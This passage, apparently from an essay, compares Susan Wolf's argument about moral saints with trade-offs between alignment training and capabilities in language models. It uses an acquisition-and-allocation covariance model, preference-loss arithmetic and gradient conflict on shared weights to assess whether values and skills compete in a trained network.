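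That inference fails when people differ in their total resources. The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong explained why in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (1986). An animal must divide its energy between reproduction and survival, yet in many species the individuals that reproduce most also survive well. They attributed this to some individuals acquiring more energy, which lets them put more into both.

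In the simplest version, an individual acquires a total T and spends a share p on one trait and the rest on another:

X = pT, Y = (1 − p)T.

For any one individual with a fixed T, each unit added to X comes out of Y, so the trade-off is exact. Across a population in which T and p vary independently and the average share is one half, the covariance between the traits is

σ_T²/4 − σ_p²(μ_T² + σ_T²),

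where μ_T is the average total and σ_T and σ_p are the standard deviations of the total and the share. Suppose the average total is 100 and the share has a standard deviation of 0.1. If totals have a standard deviation of 30, the correlation between the traits is about +0.35. If it is only 10, the correlation is about −0.60. Every individual faces the same trade-off in both populations.

A positive correlation among abilities is therefore compatible with a strict trade-off in every person, and also with no trade-off, for instance if many tests draw on the same underlying skills. To find out which is true, a researcher would have to change what one person practises and measure that person's other abilities before and after, ideally comparing the results with those of someone whose practice did not change.

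The same problem would affect a ranking in which the safest language models were also the best at mathematics, because their developers might have had more computing power and better data for both. Yuan avoided this by testing one model before and after training, and Shapira and colleagues by comparing each aligned model with its own base model.

### Which premises hold for a trained network

Wolf's argument concerns limited time, and none of these philosophers claims that a character has a fixed amount of storage. The nearest counterpart to limited time in a network is the training budget, meaning the number of examples and steps. With a fixed budget, training on values leaves fewer steps for training on routing. But developers can extend the budget without enlarging the model, so a loss from this cause does not show whether the model lacks capacity.

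Once trained, a model does not have to choose between practicing the oboe and working on famine relief, because answering one user's routing query doesn't stop it from helping another user. But time can still be limited within a single answer. Under a token limit like the one Xie and colleagues set, a model that spends many tokens considering whether a request is safe has fewer left to solve the task.

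The premise of unlimited need holds only in a weak form. The preference loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m between the better answer and the worse one widens, and it never reaches zero. But the benefit of widening the margin shrinks quickly. At a margin of 3, the loss falls about a tenth as fast as at zero, and at 6 about 0.5% as fast. For Wolf's saint, by contrast, the next hungry person matters as much as the last. Developers can also stop training whenever they like, which amounts to the fixed limit on morality that Wolf found artificial. The limit is not artificial here, because developers can stop without believing that further training would be worthless.

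Wolf's scarcity argument has no counterpart to shared weights. An hour of famine relief takes an hour from a musician's practice but doesn't change how they play. A training step on values can change the weights that routing depends on, so a network can lose a skill even when it has budget and capacity left, as the toy model of gradient conflict did. Darwin's lost taste for poetry is a closer parallel, if he was right about the cause, though in humans the loss comes from disuse.

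Two values are also incompatible in a model when they call for different answers to the same prompt. A model of any size can't both refuse a request and carry it out. Across different prompts, a network has more freedom than Wolf allows a saint, since it can write a bitterly cynical sketch for one user and comfort another. Wolf was concerned with traits that a person has unashamedly, as part of their character, and a model can write a cynical sketch on request without being cynical in that way.

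The aligned models that Shapira and colleagues tested may be the nearest case to Wolf's humourless saint. They predicted people's choices in repeated games less well than their base models did. If this is because training a model towards approved behaviour makes it predict the same behaviour from others, then the outlook that alignment produces would be incompatible with the one that prediction needs, and extra capacity would probably not fix that.
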